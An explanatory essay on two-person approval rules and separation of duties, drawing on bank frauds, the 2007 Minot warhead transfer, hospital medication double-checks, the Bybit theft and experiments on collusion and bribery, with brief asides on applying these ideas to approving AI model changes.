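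Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, did not require a second person to approve its payments. In 2010 hackers stole its online banking ID and password and wired $440,000 to Cyprus in a single payment, Krebs on Security (2014) reported. The company's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered it dual control. With dual control, the bank's software would have held a payment order submitted by one user until a second user approved it with a separate ID and password, according to the Eighth Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court that heard the case.

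Choice had signed a waiver declining dual control. It later asked whether BancorpSouth could block wires to foreign banks, and the bank said it couldn't and suggested dual control again. Choice refused because it generally had only one employee making transfers, according to the law-firm newsletter ECLR (2014). It also declined a daily limit on its wires. The court ruled that Choice had to bear the loss because the bank's security procedures, including the dual control Choice had turned down, were commercially reasonable (Justia, *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, 2014).

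Either control would probably have stopped this theft, but they have different weaknesses. A thief who had taken over a second employee's computer might have got past dual control. A daily limit of $10,000, the court's example, would have blocked the payment however many accounts the thief controlled, unless one of them could raise the limit. But it would also have hindered a business that regularly sent large sums.

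### The Clark-Wilson model

Banks had been building such controls into software since the 1960s, but nobody had a formal model of them until 1987. That year David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, an accountant at Ernst and Whinney, published "A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies". Military security policy centers on secrecy, while banks are most concerned with who can change their records and how. The paper led to a three-day meeting that October, which is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

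In the Clark-Wilson model, protected records such as account balances are called "constrained data items". Users can change them only by running approved programs, called transformation procedures, which change the records in permitted ways. For example, a program that posts a payment always takes from one account what it adds to another. Other programs, called integrity verification procedures, check that the records are valid, for instance that the books balance. Information from outside, such as a payment request, has to go through an approved program before it becomes protected data.

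The model expresses permissions as triples of a user, a program and some data. A bank might have these two:

- (Amira, *create payment*, pending payments)
- (Ben, *approve payment*, pending payments)

If Amira had ordinary write permission for the file of pending payments, she could mark her own payment as approved. Her triple lets her change the file only by running *create payment*, which can't approve anything.

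In a real office, Amira and Ben may cover for each other. If each has both permissions, fixed triples won't stop Amira from creating a payment and approving it herself. The software also has to record who created each payment and reject that person's approval. The model requires an "appropriate" policy for separating duties but, as Anderson complains, gives no guidance on what would be appropriate.

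Every approved program must also write to an append-only record, with enough information for someone to reconstruct what happened. Users can cause new entries but can't change or delete old ones. The record doesn't prevent a bad payment, but Amira can't later remove her name from the entry for one.

Finally, only special users such as security officers can change the lists of who may do what. Otherwise, in Anderson's example, a system administrator could get around the other rules by inventing two users and having one approve the other's payments. Security officers still pose a risk, so the OCC wants someone independent to promptly review every new user and permission change they enter.

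A fraud at HSBC shows that someone in a minor administrative job can enable a large theft without needing authority to make payments. A clerk whose job was to reset passwords conspired with others to change the one AT&T used for its account. They used the new password to move more than $20 million to offshore companies, and nobody recovered the money.

The Clark-Wilson model keeps a bank's records consistent, but somebody still has to check whether each payment was right. The books balance when all the account balances, with signs chosen appropriately, add up to zero. A payment subtracts an amount from one balance and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays at zero whichever account receives the money. The books therefore balance even if the money goes to a thief instead of the supplier.

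Consistent books also don't show that the assets exist, and auditors can miss fictitious assets when they take their evidence from the people they are checking. McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company, collapsed in 1938 after reporting assets of $100 million, a fifth of them fictitious. Its president had invented a foreign business, with a bogus shipping agent and a fake bank in Montreal, and the auditors hadn't checked the inventories or contacted the supposed customers. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard couldn't account for €2.1 billion that it said it held in the Philippines. For three years its auditors had relied on screenshots from the company instead of asking the banks.

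### Compulsory leave and rotation

An employee who steals one customer's payment may cover the gap with the next customer's, then cover that one with a third, and can't take a holiday without risking discovery. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised October 2025) justifies compulsory leave on the grounds that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence to stay hidden.

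Under the guidance, banks should keep employees in sensitive jobs away for at least two consecutive weeks, so that pending transactions have time to clear while the employee can't intervene. A colleague must do the absent person's daily work, because doing it is how unusual activity gets noticed. The bank learns much less if the work waits until the employee returns. The bank also has to cut off remote access, and colleagues mustn't carry out instructions that the employee phones in. Managers can grant exceptions, but they have to document them and tell the internal auditors.

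Mandatory leave lets a second person see the whole job without the bank paying two people to do it all year. The Basel Committee recommends two consecutive weeks. Leave is much less useful against a thief who steals once and needs no cover-up.

Rotating assignments has a similar effect, and the Federal Reserve accepts continuous rotation as an alternative for small banks that would struggle to spare people for two weeks. The OCC's *Internal Control* lists rotation and unscheduled reviews among typical controls. Rotation also makes it harder to plan a fraud with a particular colleague. Titan missile crews gave up this protection by staying together for months or years. Call centers get some of the same protection by assigning customers to staff at random, so an employee can't easily arrange to serve a friend.

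Checkers also need to be rotated. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) warns that an auditor who keeps doing similar tasks may become less objective and less critical. It suggests rotating auditors where the bank can do so without losing expertise, since a newcomer may check more carefully but know less about what to look for.

### Splitting the keys of a cash machine

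A cash machine encrypts a customer's PIN before sending it to the bank. Anyone who learned the machine's keys could decrypt the PINs that passed through it, so banks try to make sure no employee ever knows a complete master key. They create the key as two or more components and give each to a different person. These custodians enter their components separately, and the machine combines them.

The usual method protects the key much better than cutting it in half. Computers store a key as a string of ones and zeros. To combine two components, the machine compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. This operation is called "exclusive or" and is written ⊕. For example, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

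The custodian who holds 0110 learns nothing about the key, as long as the bank chose the other component at random. Each of the 16 possible keys corresponds to exactly one value of the missing component, and all 16 are equally likely. Many early cash machines used keys of 56 binary digits. If a bank had given each custodian half the digits, either one could have found the rest by trying at most 2²⁸ possibilities, about 268 million, which a computer can do easily. With exclusive or, each custodian would still have to search all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, about 72 quadrillion.

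A thief acting alone with one component therefore needs the other custodian's component, or a way to read the finished key out of the machine. Splitting the key gives no protection if staff at a busy branch hand both envelopes to the engineer installing the machine.

### When to add a second signature

Anderson sums up the design of internal controls as "prevent – detect – recover", and thinks the balance among the three should depend on the application. When a bank can find a loss quickly and pursue the money vigorously, as with a cashier's tray, the threat of getting caught can deter thieves. Bank guarantees like those insiders abused at Punjab National Bank need more prevention, such as dual control, because the losses come to light late.

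Large wires don't fit neatly into either category. The bank may discover a fraudulent wire the next morning, much sooner than it would discover a bad guarantee, but by then the money is gone. Lloyds' customers and the bank recovered only £47 million of the £113 million or more that Hameed stole. American companies that fail to notice a fraudulent payment by the following day usually have no redress. Detection is fast enough only if it happens before the thief can move the money, so there is a strong case for requiring a second approval before an irrevocable payment is sent.

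Even so, Anderson often prefers separating duties to requiring a second signature, partly because it divides know-how. Controls between departments may also last longer than controls within a team, because close colleagues find it hard to trust each other only partly for years.

Bank supervisors' manuals fit this view fairly well. The BIS core principles call for separating the people who commit the bank to a deal, pay out its money and keep its accounts. Barings lacked this separation when Nick Leeson's trading ruined the bank. The FDIC mentions dual approvals as a fallback for banks with too few staff to separate the jobs. A small team of AI engineers could be in the same position, with enough people for a second approval but too few for separate departments.

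The evidence for Anderson's ranking is mostly professional experience. He remarks that the accounting literature has little systematic discussion of how to design internal controls, and that a typical company works through a checklist of about 300 controls, which grows after each scandal. But he also cites a survey by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 230 American corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, employees revealed 19% of the frauds and auditors 14%. Anderson concludes that what matters most is who knows what is going on. This gives some support to spreading knowledge of a process across several jobs, though the survey didn't compare separate jobs with second signatures.

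Separating jobs also creates problems. Programmers have to build the division into each application, so the result may be obscure and less well tested than an operating system's standard access controls. Some people also have to make high-value decisions quickly, and to do so they must understand every side of a deal. Anderson estimates that a bank has thirty or forty people it has to trust, including the chief executive, chief dealer and top system administrators. He advises banks to know who these people are, keep their number small, pay them well and watch them discreetly.

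## Why a second checker often misses errors

Two checkers' mistakes often aren't independent, so an error that gets past the first is more likely to get past the second. This weakens the reason organizations add a second checker, which is that two people are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If two checkers each miss one error in ten and work independently, an error gets past both of them one time in 100. With five such checkers, it gets past all of them one time in 100,000. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes this reasoning as tempting and says the US Air Force believed it.

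The calculation multiplies the individual chances together, which is valid only if one person's miss makes the next person's no more likely. But people who had the same training or rely on the same document tend to miss the same things. Reliability engineers allow for this by treating some misses as having a common cause. If

- *p* is the chance that one checker misses an error,
- *b* is the share of those misses with a cause that makes every other checker miss too, and
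- *n* is the number of checkers,

then the chance that all of them miss it is about ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ + *bp*.

The part in brackets, (1 − *b*)*p*, is the chance that a checker misses the error for a personal reason, such as a moment's distraction. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* checkers miss it this way. The other part, *bp*, is the chance that a common cause makes them all miss it, and it stays the same however many checkers there are. The table uses *p* = 0.1, and both values of *b* are illustrative.

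| Number of checkers | All miss, if *b* = 0 | All miss, if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

With *b* at 0.3, the second checker helps a good deal, but the next three hardly help at all. Two checkers with *b* at 0.1 would miss about 1.8% of errors, so making two checkers more independent of each other can catch more errors than adding three more.

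The formula assumes that people check as carefully in a group as they do alone. Anderson doubts this and thinks that people "rely on others and slack off". If knowing that a colleague would also check raised each person's miss rate from 10% to 32%, two independent checkers would do no better than one person working alone.

### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew thought they were ferrying 12 unarmed cruise missiles, in two packages of six known as pylons. Maintenance staff had replaced the warheads in one pylon with inert payloads, but not those in the other, G2203.

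The mistake began with a scheduling change, according to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's inquiry. Maintenance supervisors had decided to prepare a different pylon in place of G2203. Schedulers updated the detailed list of jobs but not the slides that supervisors used at their meetings. Those slides, which a very junior airman produced, had replaced the printed schedule, which nobody followed. As a result, G2203 was not prepared but stayed on the list for the flight.

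Several people should still have caught the error. On the morning of August 29, a team opened the shelter where G2203 was stored among other pylons. The team was supposed to start by shining a flashlight through a small window in every missile to see what was inside. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, says this takes about 45 minutes. The team had G2203 out of the shelter in about half that time. The man in charge said he had given the job to two others, and that one of them had told him the pylon was ready. One of the two denied getting the task. G2203 also lacked the paper signs that the prepared pylon had on each side to show it was ready to ferry, and nobody reacted.

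The drivers who towed the pylons should have checked the payloads too. Crews routinely hitched up the trailers during the inspection to save time. Some witnesses told Raaberg that a driver could skip the check after confirming that somebody else had done it, but he found no credible evidence that either driver had confirmed this.

Next, the base's munitions control center approved the move. Its database would have shown that G2203 had live warheads, but the controller didn't look. He said nobody had trained him to check it, and his supervisor admitted that he had never trained any controller to.

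At the aircraft, the crew that attached the pylons confirmed that every missile was in its "safe" setting. That check couldn't have revealed the error, because a missile with a live warhead can also be set to safe, and the crew's checklist did not cover payloads. Accounts differ on whether the aircraft's crew chief had to verify the payloads. The Defense Science Board understood that he did, but *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for Air University, found that he signed for the missiles without nuclear training and that no technical order required him to check each one.

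The next morning, the B-52's radar navigator had the last chance to catch the error. The navigator was supposed to inspect all 12 missiles but looked at only one, on the pylon with the inert payloads. Half the missiles were live, so checking one at random would have given an even chance of finding a warhead, and checking one on each pylon would have guaranteed it.

The aircraft landed at Barksdale late that morning and sat there for about nine hours without the guard that nuclear weapons require. When Barksdale's handlers came to collect the missiles, they followed their checklist and looked through the windows, a check that Minot's staff had skipped. They found the warheads at most 13 minutes after the crew had unloaded the pylons, according to the U.S. Air Force timeline.

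A woman in a maintenance shop at Minot nearly stopped the move. While the team was at the shelters, she told a colleague by phone that G2203 had not been through her shop and wasn't ready. He couldn't find G2203 on a schedule, so he called a man at the shelter, who told him he was reading the wrong one. He then checked another schedule and some notes on a whiteboard. Both contained the original error and listed G2203, so he let the move go ahead. Raaberg had no doubt that the woman would have halted the operation if her colleague had called her back.

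In testimony published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Raaberg agreed with an estimate that about 25 people had failed in some duty. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton had called the incident isolated and said it involved a limited number of airmen. But the Defense Science Board talked to other crews and found widespread confusion. Some didn't think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it. The Air Force had also stopped requiring bomber crews to check serial numbers and sign a form at each handover, though missile crews still did both. The Board's explanation is more convincing, because so many unrelated lapses would be a remarkable coincidence. Raaberg's count included 10 to 15 people who made scheduling errors in the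 weeks before the flight and about 10 who broke the handling procedures on the last two days. Almost everyone who handled the missiles at Minot believed they were unarmed, so they all had the same reason not to look.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Accidents like the one at Minot are too rare to show how much a second checker usually helps. There is better evidence from hospitals, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines, and researchers can watch thousands of doses.

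Researchers distinguish between independent and "primed" checks. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and only then compares the answer with the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?"

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for only 36 (1%).

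Double-checking these doses made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

When the policy did not require a double check but nurses chose to do one anyway, the odds of an error were 29% lower, with an interval from 5% to 46%. Nurses may check more attentively when they have a reason to ask for help. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, and it is hard to separate the two explanations in an observational study. Also, 36 doses are too few to show how well independent checks work.

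*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them randomized trials. It found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduced errors or harm compared with single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two did not establish whether the checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. This advice is reasonable because the evidence counts mainly against routine primed checks, in which the first checker shares information that could influence the second.

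The reported benefits vary considerably. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was 29% lower with double-checking, whereas an independent second checker who missed one error in ten would reduce it by 90%. The difference is one fewer error for about every 1,160 medicines. At 6.4 minutes a check, a figure from a different hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours.

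A small 2018 randomized trial by Douglass and colleagues had more encouraging results. The researchers planted errors in a simulated emergency and assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks. All the nurses in the double-check group noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% of the double-check group noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the single-check group. The trial was too small to give precise estimates, but the pattern makes sense, because a nurse can spot a wrong vial by looking at the label but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose.

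Staff often skip steps of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation with planted errors, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the main obstacles.

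Colleagues may also disagree about what a second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, which compared policies at 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust that wanted the second signature to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings. Its nurses thought the signature confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe, so a chart could have two signatures even though nobody had double-checked the pump.

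### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Citibank managed a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest but sent almost $900 million, paying off the outstanding loan with its own money. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, set out what went wrong, and the Second Circuit kept the substance of his findings in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

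The bank's software could process the interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to fill in three fields directing it to an internal account. The employee who entered the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three people believed that one field was enough, although the bank's instructions required three.

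The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. The staff expected to send out the interest, so the warning didn't surprise them. They discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return the money, and the appeals court did not rule in Citibank's favor until September 2022.

A third approver gave Citibank little protection here because the approvers shared a misunderstanding. Each could have read every field on the screen carefully and still approved the payment. An approver who asked how much money in total was about to leave the bank would have seen the problem at once.

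Citigroup made a bigger mistake in April 2024, though it lost no money. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the bank had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. An employee had entered the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen, which pre-filled the amount field with 15 zeros that the user had to delete. A second employee, assigned to check the payment, approved it. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit went through, and Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later. The bank said its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving.

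The second employee probably approved the $81 trillion payment without reading the amount, since anyone who read it would almost certainly have noticed the error. The third employee may have been more attentive, but also had different evidence. Account balances show the effect of a payment, and an extra $81 trillion in a balance is hard to overlook.

### When both people see the same false screen

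Citibank's approvers misunderstood a screen that was working as designed. Thieves can also change what a screen shows, so even experts who check carefully may approve the wrong thing.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, a form of threshold approval. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to see what they were signing. Investigators found that the thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to plant code on the website. The code became active only when Bybit's wallet was in use.

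The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets. The transaction they actually signed replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the thieves controlled, and the thieves then emptied the wallet. The signers had also confirmed the transaction on small hardware devices, but these displayed technical data that was hard to interpret.

This theft could succeed even if every Bybit signer was careful and honest, because the false information came from the website they all loaded. For an error of this kind, *b* is close to 1. Adding signers who relied on the same website would have made almost no difference, and using separate computers would not have helped.

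### A separate source for the second person

The remedy is to give the second person information that neither the first person nor anyone who has deceived the first person can easily change. At Bybit, one signer could have copied the raw transaction to a separate computer and decoded it with software that didn't come from Safe's website. The decoded version would have shown an instruction that a simple transfer doesn't need. The signer could then have compared the transaction's hash, a short fingerprint, with the one on the hardware device to check that the device was about to sign the same transaction.

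This is slower than clicking a button and takes more skill, since somebody has to know what a normal transaction looks like when decoded. An exchange could reasonably save it for large transfers and any change to the wallet's own program.

Two sources can look different without being independent. The man at Minot who consulted another schedule and a whiteboard seemed to have two confirmations, but calling the maintenance shop or looking through the missile's window would have given him better evidence than both. A checker therefore needs to know where each piece of information came from.

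The order of the checks also matters, because a second person who forms a view before hearing the first person's answer can't be primed by it. The two should still talk afterwards, since an honest requester may know about a problem that the approver hasn't noticed. For a model change, the approver could retrieve the file directly from storage and rerun some of the tests before reading the requester's summary. If both engineers only read a report from the requester's testing script, a bug in that script would mislead them both.

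Even a well-informed approver with separate sources can fail to stop a bad change. The two people may be colluding, the approver may be afraid to refuse a senior colleague, or someone may change the file after the approval.

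## Collusion between the two people

Under a two-person rule, a dishonest employee has to deceive the approver, recruit the approver, or bypass the second approval. Recruiting is risky because the approver may refuse and tell a manager, and the employee could be fired before doing any harm. The rule protects against dishonest staff largely by forcing them to take this risk, but they can avoid it if an inattentive approver lets a bad change through.

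Several things make it safer to ask a colleague to collude. Friends can raise the idea as a joke and drop it if the other person objects. An approver who shares in the gains, whether through a bribe or a bonus for finishing on time, has a reason to agree. A requester who can choose any approver can pick the one most likely to go along. And if colleagues know each other's passwords, one person can both request and approve a change without asking anyone.

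Friendship can corrupt a decision even without a bribe. *Friend or foe* describes an experiment in which one participant evaluated others, and the researchers varied the social ties between them and whether the others could offer bribes. Evaluators favored people they had ties to when bribery wasn't possible, but bribes swayed them instead when it was.

### The value of choosing an approver

Suppose each colleague has a 1% chance of being willing to help an employee make a harmful change. If the company assigns an approver at random, the employee gets a willing one 1% of the time. But if the employee could safely ask 100 colleagues, the chance that all of them would be unwilling is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the employee would find at least one willing partner about 63% of the time.

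The word "safely" matters a great deal here. Suppose some of the people who refuse also report the approach, and the employee asks one colleague at a time until somebody agrees or reports it. If *a* is the share of colleagues who would agree and *r* is the share of refusers who would report, each approach ends the search with probability *s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. The chance of recruiting someone within *n* approaches is then

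(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

The first part is the chance that a search ends in agreement rather than a report, and the second is the chance that it ends within *n* approaches. The table uses *a* = 0.01 and *n* = 100.

| Refusers who report the approach | Employee finds a partner | Someone reports the employee first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 0% |
| 1% | 44% | 43% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
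| 100% | 1% | 99% |

If one in ten of the people who refuse also report the approach, the employee's chance of success falls from 63% to 9%. If all of them report it, the employee gets only one try, and choosing the approver is no better than having one assigned at random. These odds would deter most people who understood them from asking anyone.

The calculation assumes that colleagues are strangers, which understates the company's risk. Someone who knows that a friend has an even chance of agreeing can ask only that friend and succeed half the time. Random assignment of approvers removes this advantage if the first assignment is final. But if requesters can see who the approver will be, withdraw the request and resubmit it, they have the same 63% chance of drawing a willing person in 100 attempts, without having asked anyone to collude.

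An accomplice recruited in advance also weakens random assignment. With one accomplice among 20 approvers, each request has a 5% chance of reaching that person, and the chance that at least one of 20 requests does is about 64%. If the approver is assigned before seeing the content, a patient employee could submit harmless work and save the bad change for a request assigned to the accomplice.

### Shared passwords at Punjab National Bank

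In January 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian lender, complained to the authorities that the diamond merchants Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi had colluded with its staff, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. In the fraud, the merchants used letters of undertaking, a type of bank guarantee, to borrow from overseas branches of other banks, most of them Indian, while Punjab National Bank carried the risk.

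The bank sent these letters over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages and guarantees. One employee is supposed to enter each message and another to approve it. Firstpost reported, based on court documents filed by India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), that deputy branch manager Gokulnath Shetty issued the letters by logging in to SWIFT with passwords. The passwords reportedly let him both enter and approve messages.

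The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a "level-5" password, used to authorize the letters, and had shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company. A source at the investigating agency told The Wire that Modi's staff had logged in with bank officials' passwords, in return for a commission on every letter. If that is right, the borrower was approving its own guarantees. The CBI also arrested a junior employee, whose uncle told a reporter that his nephew had only followed orders.

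The letters did not appear in the bank's main ledger because the bank had not connected SWIFT to its accounting software. Staff had to enter each letter in the ledger separately, and they did not enter these. The ledger could therefore balance even though it omitted guarantees on which the bank owed money. A daily comparison of outgoing SWIFT messages with the ledger by someone outside the branch should have exposed the first missing letter.

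Astro Awani reported that a CBI official counted at least 150 fraudulent letters over seven years. Early reports put the fraud at about $1.8 billion, and later ones at about $2 billion, or 130 billion rupees. According to ICC, Shetty admitted issuing the first letters to Modi in 2010 and very many afterwards, but denied that he had gained from them. NDTV reported that the CBI later accused Shetty of taking a bribe of 10.8 million rupees from a firm that arranged guarantees for one of the jewelry companies. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the total fraud, so the size of a bribe may have little to do with the damage an insider can cause.

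In 2016, India's central bank repeatedly warned banks about misuse of SWIFT. Business Standard reported that the CBI, in its charge sheet, accused four senior people at the bank, including a former chief executive, of taking no meaningful corrective action. The CBI also alleged that a general manager had prepared a misleading reply to the central bank's questions about SWIFT and the letters.

A better choice of approver would not have helped much at this branch, because the person holding the passwords didn't need the approver.

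### How often frauds involve several people

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Nearly half involved more than one person, and those frauds cost more than those committed by one person.

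| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Large frauds may need more people, or attract more as they grow.

The survey also doesn't show how often an ordinary fraud involves collusion. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so if group frauds tend to be larger, the sample will contain too many of them. But the survey may also undercount collusion, because it leaves out undiscovered frauds, and two people who approve each other's work may be harder to catch than one. The share of cases with collusion ranged from 33% to 72% across regions,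 so the overall figure depends on where the responding members work.

Only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks from a supplier is colluding, but has not necessarily corrupted a second approver. ACFE's figures are good evidence that collusion is common among serious frauds that come to light. They don't measure how often a two-person rule fails, because nobody counted the frauds that such rules prevented.

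### Experiments on lying and bribery

Laboratory experiments can compare one person with two under the same conditions. *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested whether people lie more when they work together. Player A privately rolled a die and typed in the result. Player B saw A's number, then privately rolled a die and reported the result. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Each pair did this 20 times, and nobody could check the dice.

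Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. The 20 pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the B players reported one in every round. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time, so they lied often, but less than the pairs did.

B players also seemed to take their cue from A. In all five pairs where A reported a six all 20 times, B reported 20 matches. Only five of the B players in the other 15 pairs did so. The players couldn't talk, but B could read a long run of sixes as a fairly clear suggestion to cheat too.

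Weisel and Shalvi then changed the payments. When B earned a fixed €1, reported matches fell from 81.5% to about 42%. That is still far above the honest rate, so some B players lied purely for A's benefit. Removing A's stake in a match had a similar effect, even though B's report decided whether there was a match.

These results suggest that an approver should not gain from the approval. They are weaker evidence of how people behave when a colleague might report them, because players who lied could not be caught.

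Bribery experiments come closer to a two-person rule. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants in Munich play a game in which a briber could offer money to an official. The official could turn it down, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and grant a favor. The favor was worth 16 units to the briber but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The same people played together for ten rounds.

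In Schikora's experiment, 25% of possible deals ended in a favor when one official decided alone. Schikora also had two officials decide together, each with a veto. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the bribe failed. With two officials, 47% of deals ended in a favor when each official received the full bribe, and 42% did when they had to split it. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of going along, both would have done so only about 6% of the time.

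Officials often gave up their vetoes. When the two initially disagreed about whether to grant the favor, they ended up granting it 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% if they split it. Only about 12% of their messages mentioned the harm to others. Of the other messages that made an argument, most were about how to earn more.

In Schikora's game, a selfish official does best in the short run by taking the bribe and granting nothing. Some of the deals with a single official failed because the official cheated the briber, so the result doesn't quite mean that two people are less honest than one. Pairs were better at rewarding large bribes and refusing small ones, which kept the money coming. An approver who takes a bribe and then blocks the change is also dishonest, though real insiders might benefit from the kind of planning the pairs showed.

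Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, except that German women were less corrupt in groups.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) got a different result when they applied the rule to the people offering bribes, so that two potential bribers both had to agree before they could pay an official. The requirement made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) points out that these bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the groups in the other two experiments could.

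Horten tested this explanation with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50% of bribes and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected from two independent decisions. With the chat, individual officials accepted 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time. Talking helped the officials make the same choice without making them noticeably more willing to take bribes. They also agreed to refuse more often.

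This makes communication a good candidate for explaining the disagreement, but it isn't certain, because the studies also differ in other ways. Schikora's pairs were taking bribes and Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's were offering them, which may matter just as much. Horten's participants played for snacks, and the harm to society consisted of the experimenter tearing up a sheet of paper.

### What makes collusion harder

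The best argument for random assignment is the arithmetic, since none of these experiments compared assigned partners with chosen ones. In Horten's experiment, the officials were strangers whom the computer rematched every round, yet half a minute of private chat was enough for them to coordinate. That is a reason for caution, but the officials had no way to report each other, and the risk of being reported is what makes it dangerous to approach a stranger. Requesters and approvers still need to talk, but they could do so in a written record that other colleagues can read, where a corrupt proposal would be much riskier.

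ACFE's figures give some support to rotation. Organizations that rotated jobs or required employees to take leave had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for the others, and found frauds in 8 months instead of 12. But ACFE did not separate rotation from leave, which banks use to uncover hidden frauds, and it did not adjust for other differences between the organizations. Only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees had either measure, compared with 32% of larger ones, and small businesses also had the highest median losses, so some of the apparent benefit may come from size. At Punjab National Bank, regular rotation would at least have made it harder for one deputy manager to keep issuing letters for years.

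The evidence supports encouraging reports more strongly than paying for them. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Organizations with a hotline had median losses a third lower than those without one. Organizations that offered rewards had median losses only 7% lower than those that didn't, the smallest difference for any of the 18 controls ACFE examined, although they found frauds four months sooner. Only 14% of organizations offered rewards, and the comparison has the same weaknesses as the one for rotation.

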